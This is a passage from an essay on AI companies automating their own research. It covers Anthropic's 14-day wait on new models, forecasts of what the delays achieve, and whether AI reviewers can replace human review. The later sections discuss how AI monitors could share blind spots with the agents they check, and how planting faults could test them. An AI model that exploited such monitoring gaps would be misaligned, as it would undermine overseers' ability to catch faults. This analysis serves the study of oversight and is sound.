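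Anthropic appears to be moving in the opposite direction. Bodkin and colleagues cite an AI adoption scale by Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code. In July 2026, Cherny placed the company on the third step, where development is largely automated and people step in only for exceptions. He said it was pushing toward the fourth, where Claude starts most of the agents itself. Neither step includes a check that people understand the work.

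### Competition and the 14-day wait

All these measures take time, and a rival may skip them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives could lead to a "race to the bottom". The argument from managerial choice is that companies can still decide how to organize their work. Anthropic, for example, accepted some delay in November 2026.

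After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research to make later models more capable. The company calls this an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that the wait could grow longer. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model until at least January. Constantin's *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) adds that more than 100 employees are moving to safety work, and quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial".

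Forecasts suggest the delays will have a modest effect. Lifland reports that keeping the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that the 60-to-90-day wait Amodei has proposed for legislation would postpone it by about two months. He expects the training delay to hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates this. These are all medians from a very uncertain model. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the 14-day offer inadequate and argues that the company should stop altogether.

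Human judgment depends more on what researchers do during the wait than on its exact length. Two weeks might be enough to study how a new model makes mistakes before it starts doing capabilities research. But Anthropic's stated commitment only restricts how the company uses the new model. Older models can continue their research, and nobody has to understand anything before the two weeks end. If the wait ended only after the responsible team had passed a comprehension audit, the company would have a reason to spend the time on understanding. A month earlier, Bodkin and colleagues had found no published plan for slowing AI development that included such a condition.

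In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that competition can also spread good practices. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. This is weak evidence because Amodei is describing his own company's influence, but competition for recruits could plausibly spread good job design too. AI researchers are scarce, and many would probably rather work on a whole problem than on a queue of approvals.

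Voluntary adoption is less likely to work for measures that slow researchers down or expose what they don't know, so those measures may need outside pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. An auditor testing what staff understand would need that access, but according to Bodkin and colleagues, neither commitment includes such testing.

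### Letting AI review replace human review

The opposing view is that companies should stop relying on human review wherever AI does it better. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 90% of faults and a person catches 40%, with equally few false alarms. If the person made the decision, six times as many faults would get through. Adding her review to the AI's would help little if she rarely caught what it missed. Chan and colleagues also expect that automated tools could become more effective than people at overseeing AI research. People could still set the goals, and could spend the hours saved on review choosing and designing experiments.

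Bodkin and colleagues reply that AI review can't replace human understanding until someone shows that the review is adequate. This seems to unfairly hold AI to a higher standard than people, since nobody has shown that human review of AI research is adequate either, and Green found that human oversight often fails in government.

Evidence that an AI reviewer is reliable has to come from outside the reviewer and the agents it checks. If they share a blind spot, the faults they both miss will not appear in the company's records, and the reviewer will look better than it is. Ding and colleagues found little independent checking among published research agents. Nine of the systems they examined could run repeated rounds of research on their own, but only one tested its results against an outside measurement as it went, and it predates agents built on language models. Their survey covers public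 systems, so the leading companies may have better checks internally.

Planted faults could supply the independent evidence, as long as people outside the team chose them. The formula for comprehension audits also gives the number of faults to plant. A reviewer that misses 1% of faults would catch n planted faults in a row with probability 0.99^n, which falls below 5% when n reaches 299. To be 95% confident that the reviewer misses less than 1% of faults, the testers would therefore have to plant 299 and see it catch every one. To be equally confident that it misses less than 5%, they would need only 59.

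That confidence would apply only to the kinds of fault the testers had planted. The testers would have to include some faults that people tend to miss, such as test questions hidden in the training data, and repeat the test whenever the company changed the reviewer or the agents. A company that let AI take over its reviews would therefore still need some people who knew from experience how experiments go wrong.
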